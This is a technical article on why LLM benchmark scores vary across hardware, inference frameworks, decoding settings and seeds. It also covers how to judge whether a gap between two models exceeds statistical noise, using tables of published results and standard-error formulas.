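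If each token had an independent 0.48% chance of changing, a 300-token answer would differ somewhere in 76% of cases and a 3,000-token answer almost always. As with sampling, most such differences change only the wording, but some lead to a different letter. If one-letter answers changed at the same rate, batching would change about one letter on GPQA Diamond, worth half a point at most. The true number could be higher, because hard questions probably produce more near-ties between letters.

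### Twelve hardware set-ups

The often-quoted figure that hardware can change a reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2025). Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under vLLM with greedy decoding. They tested twelve set-ups, varying only the GPU type (NVIDIA L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The tasks were AIME 2024, MATH500 and three sets of programming problems, none of them multiple-choice.

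The table shows the standard deviation of the score across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
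| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9% in the table's top left cell is a standard deviation, so the best and worst set-ups were further apart than that. But on a test of only 30 questions, independent random runs can have a standard deviation of up to 9.1 points, if the model has a 50% chance of getting each question right. Changing the hardware therefore affected this model's score about as much as drawing fresh random tokens would have. On MATH500, the same model's score varied by only one point, although more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point in the text.

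Yuan and colleagues did not test GPQA Diamond. If greedy runs of this model behave like random ones there too, their scores would have a standard deviation of about three points, as in Zhu and colleagues' seed data for the same model under sampling.

Choosing a particular batch size is unlikely to make answers more consistent, because studies have found conflicting effects. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with smaller batches, *Beyond Reproducibility* reports more with larger ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64.

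Some differences between machines come from the prompt rather than from rounding. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt, so the prompts change if a test runs past midnight. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make up to 37.6% of prompts appear to diverge between GPUs. They fixed the date in their later runs.

### Ten runs of MMLU at temperature 0

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence for multiple-choice questions in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models ten times on each of four MMLU subjects and four tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, with temperature 0, top-p 1 and a fixed seed. They neither asked the models to reason step by step nor limited them to one-letter answers.

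The table covers three tasks, with worked examples in the prompt. The first figure in each cell shows how many questions got the same answer option in all ten runs, and the second shows how many got exactly the same text.

| Model | MMLU public relations | MMLU college mathematics | BIG-Bench Hard logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87.3% / 82.7% | 89.0% / 76.0% | 84.4% / 34.8% |
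| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 37.3% | 50.0% / 0% | 99.6% / 36.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.4% / 73.6% | 22.0% / 0% | 85.2% / 50.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 81.8% / 17.3% | 25.0% / 0% | 97.2% / 49.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 62.7% / 10.9% | 7.0% / 0% | 74.8% / 16.4% |

Across runs, a model's answers matched more often than its full texts, and models that wrote longer outputs were less consistent. On some tasks, a model's highest and lowest scores in ten runs were 5 to 15 points apart. The paper also reports a gap of about 70 points, which compares the share of college mathematics questions that Mixtral got right at least once (75%) with the share it got right every time (3%), not the scores of two runs.

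All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Atil and colleagues used them through hosted services, so they could not see the batch sizes, hardware or optimisations. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without optimisations, its output was the same every time. In the IBM study, Mixtral's three-token answers also hardly varied, even at temperature 1.0. The low agreement in the table therefore reflects the hosting and the length of the answers more than the weights.

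### Caching and broken ties

Pape and colleagues sent one question at a time, so batch size could not explain the gaps between their frameworks. They traced some of the gaps to prefix caching, which is on by default in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama. The table shows how GPQA Diamond scores changed, in points, when they switched prefix caching off.

| Framework | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen3 4B |
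|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Ollama | +1.01 | +3.54 | −1.01 |
| SGLang | +0.51 | −0.50 | +1.01 |
| vLLM | 0.00 | +0.50 | +0.04 |

With the cache switched off, the DeepSeek model answered seven more questions correctly in Ollama and one fewer in llama.cpp. Neither change shows that caching helps or harms accuracy. Two sampled runs of this model typically differ by four or five points on GPQA Diamond, so the 3.54-point gain in Ollama is unremarkable if switching off the cache makes many long answers diverge from those in the cached run.

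LMDeploy also introduced variation in how it broke ties between tokens. In FP16, two tokens can have exactly the same logit. PyTorch, which transformers runs on, always takes the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy searched for the top token in parallel, so its choice between tied tokens depended on hardware timing. When Pape and colleagues changed LMDeploy to follow PyTorch's rule, the DeepSeek model's score fell by 3.54 points, Qwen3 4B's fell by 0.50 and Llama's stayed the same. No numerical optimisation they tested consistently raised or lowered scores.

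Greedy decoding also gave different scores across runs within a single framework. Under vLLM, the GPQA Diamond score of Qwen3 Thinking 30B had a standard deviation of 2.6 points over twelve runs that differed only in the seed. Pape and colleagues did not trace the cause for this model.

Changes were smaller on GSM8K, a longer test. Moving two models from an H100 to an L40 GPU changed their scores by less than a point in every framework, and raising the batch size from one to four changed them by at most about half a point.

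### What repeatable answers cost

Running a model in FP32 removes most of the variation, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between set-ups.

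The other main option is to use kernels whose results don't depend on batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds, the first version with these kernels took 55, and an improved version took 42. The developers of SGLang built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, which would lengthen a one-hour benchmark run to about 80 minutes. In 50 trials of one test, SGLang's normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode gave one.

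Both frameworks now include such a mode, and both leave it off by default:

- In SGLang, the start-up option is `--enable-deterministic-inference`. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, it also works with sampling and uses a seed of 42 if the request has none.
- In vLLM, testers set the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` to 1. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta version in late 2026. It lists the models that the developers have checked, among them Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, and warns that the mode may be slower.

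Some researchers try to avoid the slowdown by checking only part of the work. *LLM-42* (2026) checks only requests that need repeatable output. MarginGate recalculates a token only when the top two logits are close. With Llama-3.1-8B, Chu and colleagues checked 18.6% of tokens this way and got identical answers at every batch size they tested.

None of these kernels or checks ensures the same answer on a different type of GPU. vLLM guarantees repeatable results only on the same hardware and version. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that perform the same additions in the same order on every GPU. With these kernels, a model's linear layers, which do most of the calculation, gave identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Other parts of the model still use ordinary code, so their results could differ between GPUs.

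## Should every model be run with the same decoding settings?

It depends on what the tester wants to measure. Testers mostly follow one of four policies, and each measures something different:

| Policy | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding for every model | How often the model reaches the right answer by always taking its most probable token |
| One shared sampling configuration | How the models perform under one fixed set of conditions |
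| Each model's recommended settings | How the model performs as its developer ships it |
| Likelihood scoring | Whether the model finds the right option most probable, even if it would not write it |

None of these approaches measures a model's best possible performance, which would require searching over settings for each model. Someone choosing a model will usually learn most from scores obtained with each model's recommended settings.

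The choice of shared decoding settings can decide which model wins. Suppose two invented models, M and N, take a 100-question test with one-letter answers. M gives the right letter a probability of 0.55 on 70 questions and 0.05 on the other 30. N gives it 0.95 on 65 questions and 0.05 on the other 35. With greedy decoding, M wins 70 to 65 because it ranks the right answer first on more questions. With sampling at temperature 1, N wins by an average of 63.5 to 40 because it gives the right answer a much higher probability on the questions where it ranks that answer first.

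### Greedy decoding for every model

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the seed, temperature and cut-offs can't give any model an advantage, and one run takes little compute. The case for it is strongest when models answer with a single letter, because the score then measures how often the model gives the right letter the highest probability.

The case for using greedy decoding with every model is weaker for models that reason at length, which can get stuck repeating themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, ran nine open-weight reasoning models on AIME mathematics problems at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. At low temperature, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 looped in 76% of its answers,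 and the 32-billion version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but QwQ-32B, the larger model that generated its training examples, looped in only 4%. Greedy decoding for all therefore puts small distilled models at a disadvantage. It also affects hard questions more. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

Pipis and colleagues propose a mechanism for this. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training examples take the correct next step 70% of the time and restate a known fact 30% of the time. If the small model can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones, it splits the 70% evenly among all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is now the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it, and may pick it again at the next similar point. With sampling, the model would move on 70% of the time, although usually with a wrong step.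 Pipis and colleagues therefore call a higher temperature a stopgap, since it breaks the loops but the small models still write longer answers than their teacher.

*Quickstart*, the guide to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, gives the same warning. It tells users of the thinking mode "DO NOT use greedy decoding" because it can lower performance and cause endless repetition. The harm may be smaller on multiple-choice tests. In the framework comparison by Pape and colleagues, a Qwen3 thinking model scored between 69% and 73% on GPQA Diamond with greedy decoding, so its performance did not collapse, though it might have scored higher with Qwen's recommended settings.

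Some models can't be included in a greedy comparison. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested 53 models through online services for *M-GATE*, a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages. Some reasoning models did not accept a temperature of 0 while reasoning was on. For these, the researchers left the temperature out of the request and marked the results with an asterisk, so the benchmark's temperature-0 results include runs at other temperatures. This is mainly a problem with hosted models, because testers who run an open-weight model locally can control how the framework picks tokens.

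The choice between temperature 0 and a model's default temperature may matter little for short answers. Burkert and colleagues compared the two settings for five models, each judging whether 600 sentences contained an error. They treated the settings as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference stayed within five percentage points. Four models met this criterion, while the fifth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 3.4 points lower at its default temperature. Four of five models also met the criterion on the translation task.

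### One sampling configuration for every model

A shared sampling configuration applies the same temperature and cut-offs to every model. It avoids most greedy loops, and no developer can gain an advantage by recommending favourable settings. It also makes results from different research groups easier to compare, which is often difficult with published scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) lists the settings behind the AIME 2024 results of 21 open-weight reasoning models. The table shows five of these models.

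| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Token limit | Runs | Test software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 | not given |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 | evalchemy |
| s1.1-7B | 0 | not given | 32,768 | 64 | LM Evaluation Harness |
| LIMR | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 | custom |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 | custom |

These differences are large enough to matter on small mathematics tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine models, average accuracy changed by up to 15%. Varying top-p changed it by up to 8%. The test software may matter too. With the same settings and seeds, s1.1-7B averaged 22.2% on AIME 2024 in one program and 17.7% in another, while a DeepSeek model scored 26.6% in both. Each figure averages only three runs on 30 questions, so the 4.5-point gap could be due to chance.

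The choice of a shared temperature can favour one model over another, as it did with the Llama-3-8B base model and deepseek-llm-7b in the IBM study. A tester can therefore unintentionally determine which model scores higher.

Song and colleagues showed in 2024 that switching between greedy decoding and a shared sampling configuration can also change rankings. Their example uses Arena-Hard, which measures how often a model's answers to 500 open-ended technical requests beat a baseline model's. Qwen2-7B-Instruct led Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy decoding but trailed by 16.1 to 18.4 with sampling at temperature 1.

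Their MMLU-Redux scores contain rank changes as well:

| Model | Greedy score | Rank | Average of 32 sampled runs | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 83.2 | 1 | 82.2 | 2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 82.6 | 2 | 82.4 | 1 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 52.1 | 5 | 49.6 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 49.7 | 6 | 48.4 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.8 | 7 | 50.7 | 5 |

The change at the top means little, because the two models are less than a point apart in both rankings. Llama's rise from last to fifth is more substantial, since it went from 4.3 points behind Yi-1.5-6B-Chat to 1.1 points ahead. All these models are now old.

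### Each model's recommended settings

Recommended settings give each model the conditions its developer considers suitable. In their GPQA Diamond experiments, Zhu and colleagues used the developer's recommended values where these existed, then those of the base model, and otherwise vLLM's defaults.

A model may not have a single recommended configuration. For Qwen3, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode, and a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 in non-thinking mode. It also suggests a presence penalty between 0 and 2 to reduce repetition, and warns that high values may slightly lower performance. For QwQ-32B, Zhu and colleagues found official ranges of 20 to 40 for top-k and 0 to 2 for the presence penalty. They settled on 30 and 1, but another tester could follow the same advice and use different values. Documentation can also contradict itself. The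 user PhilippeEiffel pointed out in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* that two sections of the page for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B recommend different values.

A more serious objection is that developers could choose the settings that score best on popular benchmarks. None of these studies shows a developer doing so, but one shows how much a developer might gain. In *Configuration Over Selection*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 open-weight models on an open-ended coding task in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They then ran three of the models under 108 combinations of temperature, top-p, repetition penalty and presence penalty. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved at the first attempt. The default is a temperature and top-p of 1.0 with no penalties. These are vLLM's fallback values and may differ from the settings the developers recommend.

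| Model | VerilogEval, default | VerilogEval, best setting | RTLLM, default | RTLLM, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.4 | 62.6 | 38.3 | 57.5 |
| Qwen-3.5 397B | 61.9 | 84.5 | 46.8 | 59.6 |
| GLM-5 | 62.6 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 61.7 |

Tuning the decoding settings narrowed the gap between the best and worst model on RTLLM from 10.6 points to 4.2. On VerilogEval, it widened the gap from 5.2 points to 21.9 because Qwen gained far more than the others. Qwen was slightly behind GLM-5 on VerilogEval at the default settings but 17 points ahead at its best setting.

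Luck probably accounts for part of these gains. Every RTLLM score is a multiple of 1/47, so each setting was probably run once on 47 tasks. If $p$ is the model's chance of solving a task and $p(1-p)$ averages 0.10 across tasks, a single run has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The best and worst of 108 runs would then typically be about five standard deviations apart, or 23 points, even if the settings had no effect. The largest gap Shao and colleagues measured between a model's best and worst settings was 25.5 points, for GPT-OSS on RTLLM. VerilogEval appears to have 155 tasks, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 13 points. Qwen's gap there was 24.5 points, so its settings very probably mattered.

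The best settings on one test did not predict the best settings on the other. The two tests' rankings of the 108 combinations were weakly correlated for GPT-OSS, and the correlation was not statistically significant for the other two models. Either chance or a real difference between the tests would produce this pattern.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. This aims to measure each model's best performance, and it gives weaker models a fair chance. It also exposed some inflated claims. Open-RS1's developers reported gains of 10% to 15% on several mathematics tests from further training a DeepSeek model. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the decoding settings for both models and re-ran them, Open-RS1 averaged 28.9% on AIME 2024 and the original 28.7%. DeepScaleR, trained from the same DeepSeek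 model, kept a clear lead with 37.0%.

However, if testers tune settings on the same questions they use for the reported scores, the best setting wins partly by luck. Tuning on separate questions avoids this, provided they resemble the test closely enough for the settings to carry over. Zhu and colleagues add that testers should re-run the models they compare against under their own test conditions instead of copying official scores.

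### Likelihood scoring with no sampling

Likelihood scoring comes closest to measuring what a model knows, separately from how well it writes an answer. The model generates no text, so it can't loop, run out of tokens or put its answer in a form that the script fails to read. The method also works well for base models, which often continue the prompt instead of answering it.

The main weakness of likelihood scoring is that it doesn't test models the way people use them, which is by generating text. A reasoning model may need several hundred tokens to work out an answer, and likelihood scoring normally lets it generate none. The score can therefore understate how well the model would do in use, and by different amounts for different models.

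The ranking can change too. When Parupudi switched to likelihood scoring, which also changed the prompt, llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b led with about 61% each, and gemma4-31b, which had won under the reference setup, dropped out of the top eight.

### How rankings changed across 26 test set-ups

Identical decoding settings also don't guarantee a stable ranking. In Parupudi's experiment, all the models used greedy decoding, yet four of them came first in at least one of the 26 set-ups (four prompt layouts with six option orders each, plus the two likelihood versions). Gemma4-31b won 16 and qwen3-14b won 8, usually by about 100 or more of the 3,679 questions. The other two models won one each, by one and three questions.

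Which model won depended largely on how the options were labelled. Gemma4-31b won all 12 set-ups in two of the three layouts that used the letters A to D, and qwen3-14b won all six that used the digits 1 to 4. But the winning scores were only 60% to 63% with digits, compared with 87% to 89% in the reference layout. The script marked answers without a readable digit as wrong, and the results do not separate these from other wrong answers, so the digit scores may partly reflect whether models followed the format.

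Parupudi calls a question fragile for a model if the model gets it right in some set-ups and wrong in others. The average question was fragile for 85% of the models. For neighbouring models in the ranking, questions that were fragile for at least one of the two accounted for an average of 95.7% of the gap in their scores. Parupudi concludes that the stable questions don't support the ranking.

That figure is less striking than it looks. The questions that both neighbours answered stably numbered between 72 and 336, or about 4% of the test on average. The other 96% of questions produced about 96% of the gap, as expected from their share of the test. A question also counts as fragile if just one of its 26 results differs. The changes in rank are better evidence. A typical set-up reversed the order of about 29% of model pairs compared with the reference ranking. Parupudi did not measure sampling,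 so the experiment can't show whether the prompt or the random draws matter more.

### Fixed seeds and changing seeds

Under the two sampling policies, the tester also has to decide how to set the seed. The common advice is to fix it so that others can repeat the run. Zhu and colleagues instead recommend using a new seed for each run and reporting the average with a confidence interval.

A fixed seed helps to replay a run, for example to find out why a model gave a strange answer or to check a published result, while changing the seed between runs helps to estimate the model's average performance. In Zhu and colleagues' data, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 58.6% on GPQA Diamond with one fixed seed, but averaged 54.7% over 64 runs with different seeds. Repeating the fixed-seed run would have given nearly the same 58.6% each time, making that score look more reliable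 than it was.

If testers vary the seed without recording it, others can check whether a new average is close to the published one, but they can't regenerate the original answers. Testers can avoid this by using a different seed for each run and question and publishing the full list. The average still estimates the model's performance, and anyone with the same hardware and software has a good chance of reproducing a particular run.

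Giving two models the same seed does not make a comparison fairer, because a seed that raises one model's score may lower the other's.

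## When is a gap between two models larger than the noise?

A gap between two models is unlikely to be due to chance if it is at least twice its standard error, the typical distance between a measured value and the true one. At mid-range scores, this threshold is about six or seven points on GPQA Diamond and less than two points on a 3,000-question test. Repeated runs lower the threshold, but only to a limit.

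### Two kinds of uncertainty

A score depends on which questions happened to be in the test and on which tokens the framework happened to draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. Let $p$ be the model's probability of answering a question correctly. If the model answers each of $n$ questions $K$ times, the variance of its average score is

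$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{K}\right]$$

The first term measures how much $p$ differs from question to question. The second is the average $p(1-p)$ from the variance formula for a single run. Adding questions (raising $n$) shrinks both terms, while repeating the test (raising $K$) shrinks only the second.

The balance between the two terms differs considerably across the DeepSeek models in Zhu and colleagues' seed data. On GPQA Diamond, the 7B model averaged 54.7%, with an average $p(1-p)$ of about 0.20, which leaves about 0.045 for the first term. The 14B model averaged 61.3%, with an average $p(1-p)$ of about 0.10, which leaves about 0.14. The table gives the standard errors in points.

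| Runs | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Sixteen runs halve the standard error for the 7B model but barely reduce it for the 14B model, which already answers most questions the same way each time. Epoch AI, a research group that runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, reports similar standard errors of 2.6 to 2.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 3 and Mistral Large.

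Whether the first term matters depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the expected score on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, the expected score on the wider pool. With enough runs, a tester can measure benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for checking a published score, but someone choosing a model for their own questions needs generalized accuracy.

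### A paired comparison on 198 questions

Suppose two models, X and Y, each take GPQA Diamond once. Both are right on 90 questions and both are wrong on 68. X alone is right on 24, and Y alone is right on 16. X therefore scores 57.6% and Y 53.5%, a gap of 4.0 points.

Only the 40 questions on which one model was right and the other wrong contribute to the gap. If $b$ is the number that only X got right and $c$ the number that only Y got right, the standard error of the gap is

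$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{198}\sqrt{40 - \frac{64}{198}} \approx 0.032$$

The gap is 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.2 to +10.3 points. Two equally good models would differ by this much or more about one time in five, so the gap is not statistically significant.

A tester who ignored the pairing would get a standard error of 5.0 points, because each score has one of 3.5. The paired figure is smaller because both models tend to find the same questions hard. Miller gives the general relation, in which $r$ is the correlation between the two models' question scores:

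$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_X^2 + \mathrm{SE}_Y^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_X\,\mathrm{SE}_Y}$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.59. Pairing costs no extra computation, but it requires the result for every question, not just the two scores.

With 3,000 questions and the same proportions, the verdict changes.

| Questions | Only X right | Only Y right | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
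|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 24 | 16 | 4.0 | 3.2 | −2.2 to 10.3 |
| 3,000 | 364 | 242 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 to 5.6 |

The gap is now almost five standard errors, and one this large would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. At these proportions, the gap would become significant at about 470 questions, slightly more than the 448 in GPQA's main set. Detecting such a gap 80% of the time takes about 960 questions.

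McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, checks whether the 40 disagreements are split more unevenly than 40 coin flips would usually be. In its exact form, it gives a p-value of 0.27 for a split of 24 to 16. The split would have to be at least 27 to 13, a gap of 7.1 points, for the p-value to fall below the usual limit of 0.05. A lead of five questions can't be significant, because even a split of 5 to 0 has a p-value of 0.06, so a lead on GPQA Diamond must be at least 3.0 points to be significant.

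Significance also depends on how many questions one model gets right and the other gets wrong. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare versions of a pipeline in which two language models work on the same GPQA question in turn. One version led another by 4.5 points: it alone was right on 16 questions, and the other alone was right on 7. With these 23 disagreements, the standard error was 2.4 points and the p-value was 0.095. A lead of 14.6 points, from 45 questions against 16, had a p-value of 0.0003.

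Pape and colleagues compared the ranking of their five models with the ranking under transformers for 20 combinations of framework and test, and it changed in only one, GPQA Diamond under LMDeploy. Qwen3 4B led DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B by 35.86% to 33.33% under transformers but trailed by 35.35% to 35.86% under LMDeploy. Neither lead is more than five questions, so neither can be significant. All other neighbours in the GPQA Diamond ranking under transformers were at least 8.6 points apart.

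Each of these four greedy scores was identical across the twelve seeds. A tester who measured only run-to-run variation would have reported zero error for both models and still found a different winner under each framework.

### Estimating the threshold from published scores

Readers often have only the two published scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule of thumb for this case. The paired standard error of a gap is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is now the score itself. For X and Y, the rule gives 3.5 points, close to the 3.2 from the full calculation. The table applies the rule to three multiple-choice tests.

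| Test | Questions | Typical score | Gap needed for significance, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 60% | 6.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 90% | 4.2 |
| MMLU-Redux, earlier version | 3,000 | 60% | 1.8 |
| MMLU-Redux, earlier version | 3,000 | 80% | 1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 70% | 0.8 |

These thresholds assume one run per model and independently drawn questions. Most of Wang's worked examples are code and mathematics tests, so the rule is less certain for multiple-choice questions. It does not apply to models that share most of their errors, such as two versions of the same model, for which a smaller gap may be enough.

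Two models' error bars can fail to overlap even when the gap between their scores is not statistically significant. Epoch AI draws its error bars one standard error above and below each score. If both scores have standard errors of 2.7 points, the bars stop overlapping at a gap of 5.4 points, but in an unpaired comparison the gap must be about 7.5 points to be significant.

### Questions that come in groups

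The formulas so far treat questions as independent. In some tests, several questions share a text or a subject, and a model that struggles with one is likely to struggle with the rest. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only X is right on question $i$, −1 if only Y is right and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar d$ be the average. The calculation adds up the deviations within each group $g$ before squaring them:

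$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\left(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i - \bar d)\right)^2}$$

The standard error grows if X's advantage comes from a few groups, because the deviations within each group add up. They nearly cancel if the advantage is spread evenly over the groups. Miller applied the single-model version to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

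MMLU and its successors group their questions by subject. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared neighboring models in the top ten of a public MMLU-Pro leaderboard. Kotawala called a gap resolved if the test had enough questions to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time, which requires the gap to be about 2.8 standard errors instead of 2. Treating the questions as independent left four of the nine gaps unresolved, and grouping them into the test's 14 subjects left six unresolved.

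The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to resolve that gap. Accounting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the requirement to 13,621, more than the test contains, because much of the difference came from particular subjects. Fourteen groups give only a rough estimate, and the result depends on how the questions are grouped. When Kotawala grouped them by difficulty, all nine gaps were unresolved. The correction makes sense if the 14 subjects stand for a wider range of knowledge, but a tester who cares only about those subjects doesn't need it.

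Kotawala also compared five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four smaller tests, three of them multiple-choice. None of the seven gaps of two points or less was resolved, but all 23 gaps above five points were. A Python library, *evalci* (2026), runs paired and clustered comparisons directly on the output of the LM Evaluation Harness.

### How many runs are enough?

*Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) repeated two tests up to 30 times with six models. The tests, one with 100 questions and the other with 5,760, covered compass directions, such as which way someone watching a sunset is facing. The prompt told the models to reply with only the answer.

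Their measure is a prediction interval, the range that should contain the average of a second set of $n$ runs 95% of the time:

$$\bar{x} \pm t \cdot s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average score, $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the poor estimate of $s$ that a few runs give. The value of $t$ is 4.3 for three runs and 2.1 for sixteen. Blackwell and colleagues suggest adding runs until the whole interval is narrower than a target, such as one percentage point.

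At temperature 0 with a fixed seed, the models rarely needed more than three runs to reach that target. With default settings, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo reached it within four runs on the 5,760-question test. On the 100-question test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the small Llama 3 model did not reach it in 30 runs. The Llama model, which ran locally in Ollama, gave the same answers every time when the seed was fixed.

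Three runs are not enough to tell a gap from noise when models sample their answers to a short, hard test. The table shows the half-width of the prediction interval, in points, for typical standard deviations of 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.6 points on a 3,000-question test.

| Runs | GPQA Diamond | 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±8.8 | ±2.1 |
| 5 | ±4.4 | ±1.1 |
| 10 | ±2.5 | ±0.6 |
| 16 | ±1.9 | ±0.5 |

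An interval one point wide would take about 14 runs on the longer test and about 190 on GPQA Diamond. That many runs would be wasteful for comparing models, because the interval reflects only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions, and the choice of questions would remain a much larger source of uncertainty.

For the same reason, a difference between averages over many runs can be statistically significant but too small to be useful. Blackwell and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 100 questions 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The averages were 83.3% and 84.0%, a significant difference (p = 0.013) that amounts to less than one question.

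Miller's criterion is to repeat until the answer variance, divided by $K$, is much smaller than the question variance. For a comparison of X and Y, the smallest gap that a test detects 80% of the time is

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_X^2/K + \sigma_Y^2/K}{n}}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' probabilities of being right, and each $\sigma^2$ is a model's average $p(1-p)$. Miller assumes that the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. On 198 questions, going from one run to ten then lowers $\delta$ from 13.2 to 7.5 points. These figures are slightly too high, because the stated assumptions give an $\omega^2$ of 1/12 and the calculation uses 1/9. With 1/12, $\delta$ falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, and unlimited runs would leave it at 5.7.

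Blackwell and colleagues recommend temperature 0 partly because it needs fewer runs. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to save runs, since this can turn answer variance into question variance, and repeated runs reduce only answer variance. Suppose a true-or-false test is answered with one token, and the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. Greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into 1 and every other into 0, which removes the answer variance but raises the question variance to 1/4. A single run is equally uncertain at both temperatures, but more runs reduce the uncertainty only at temperature 1. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this pattern. The total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2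 and 0.8, but answer variance made up most of it only at 0.8.

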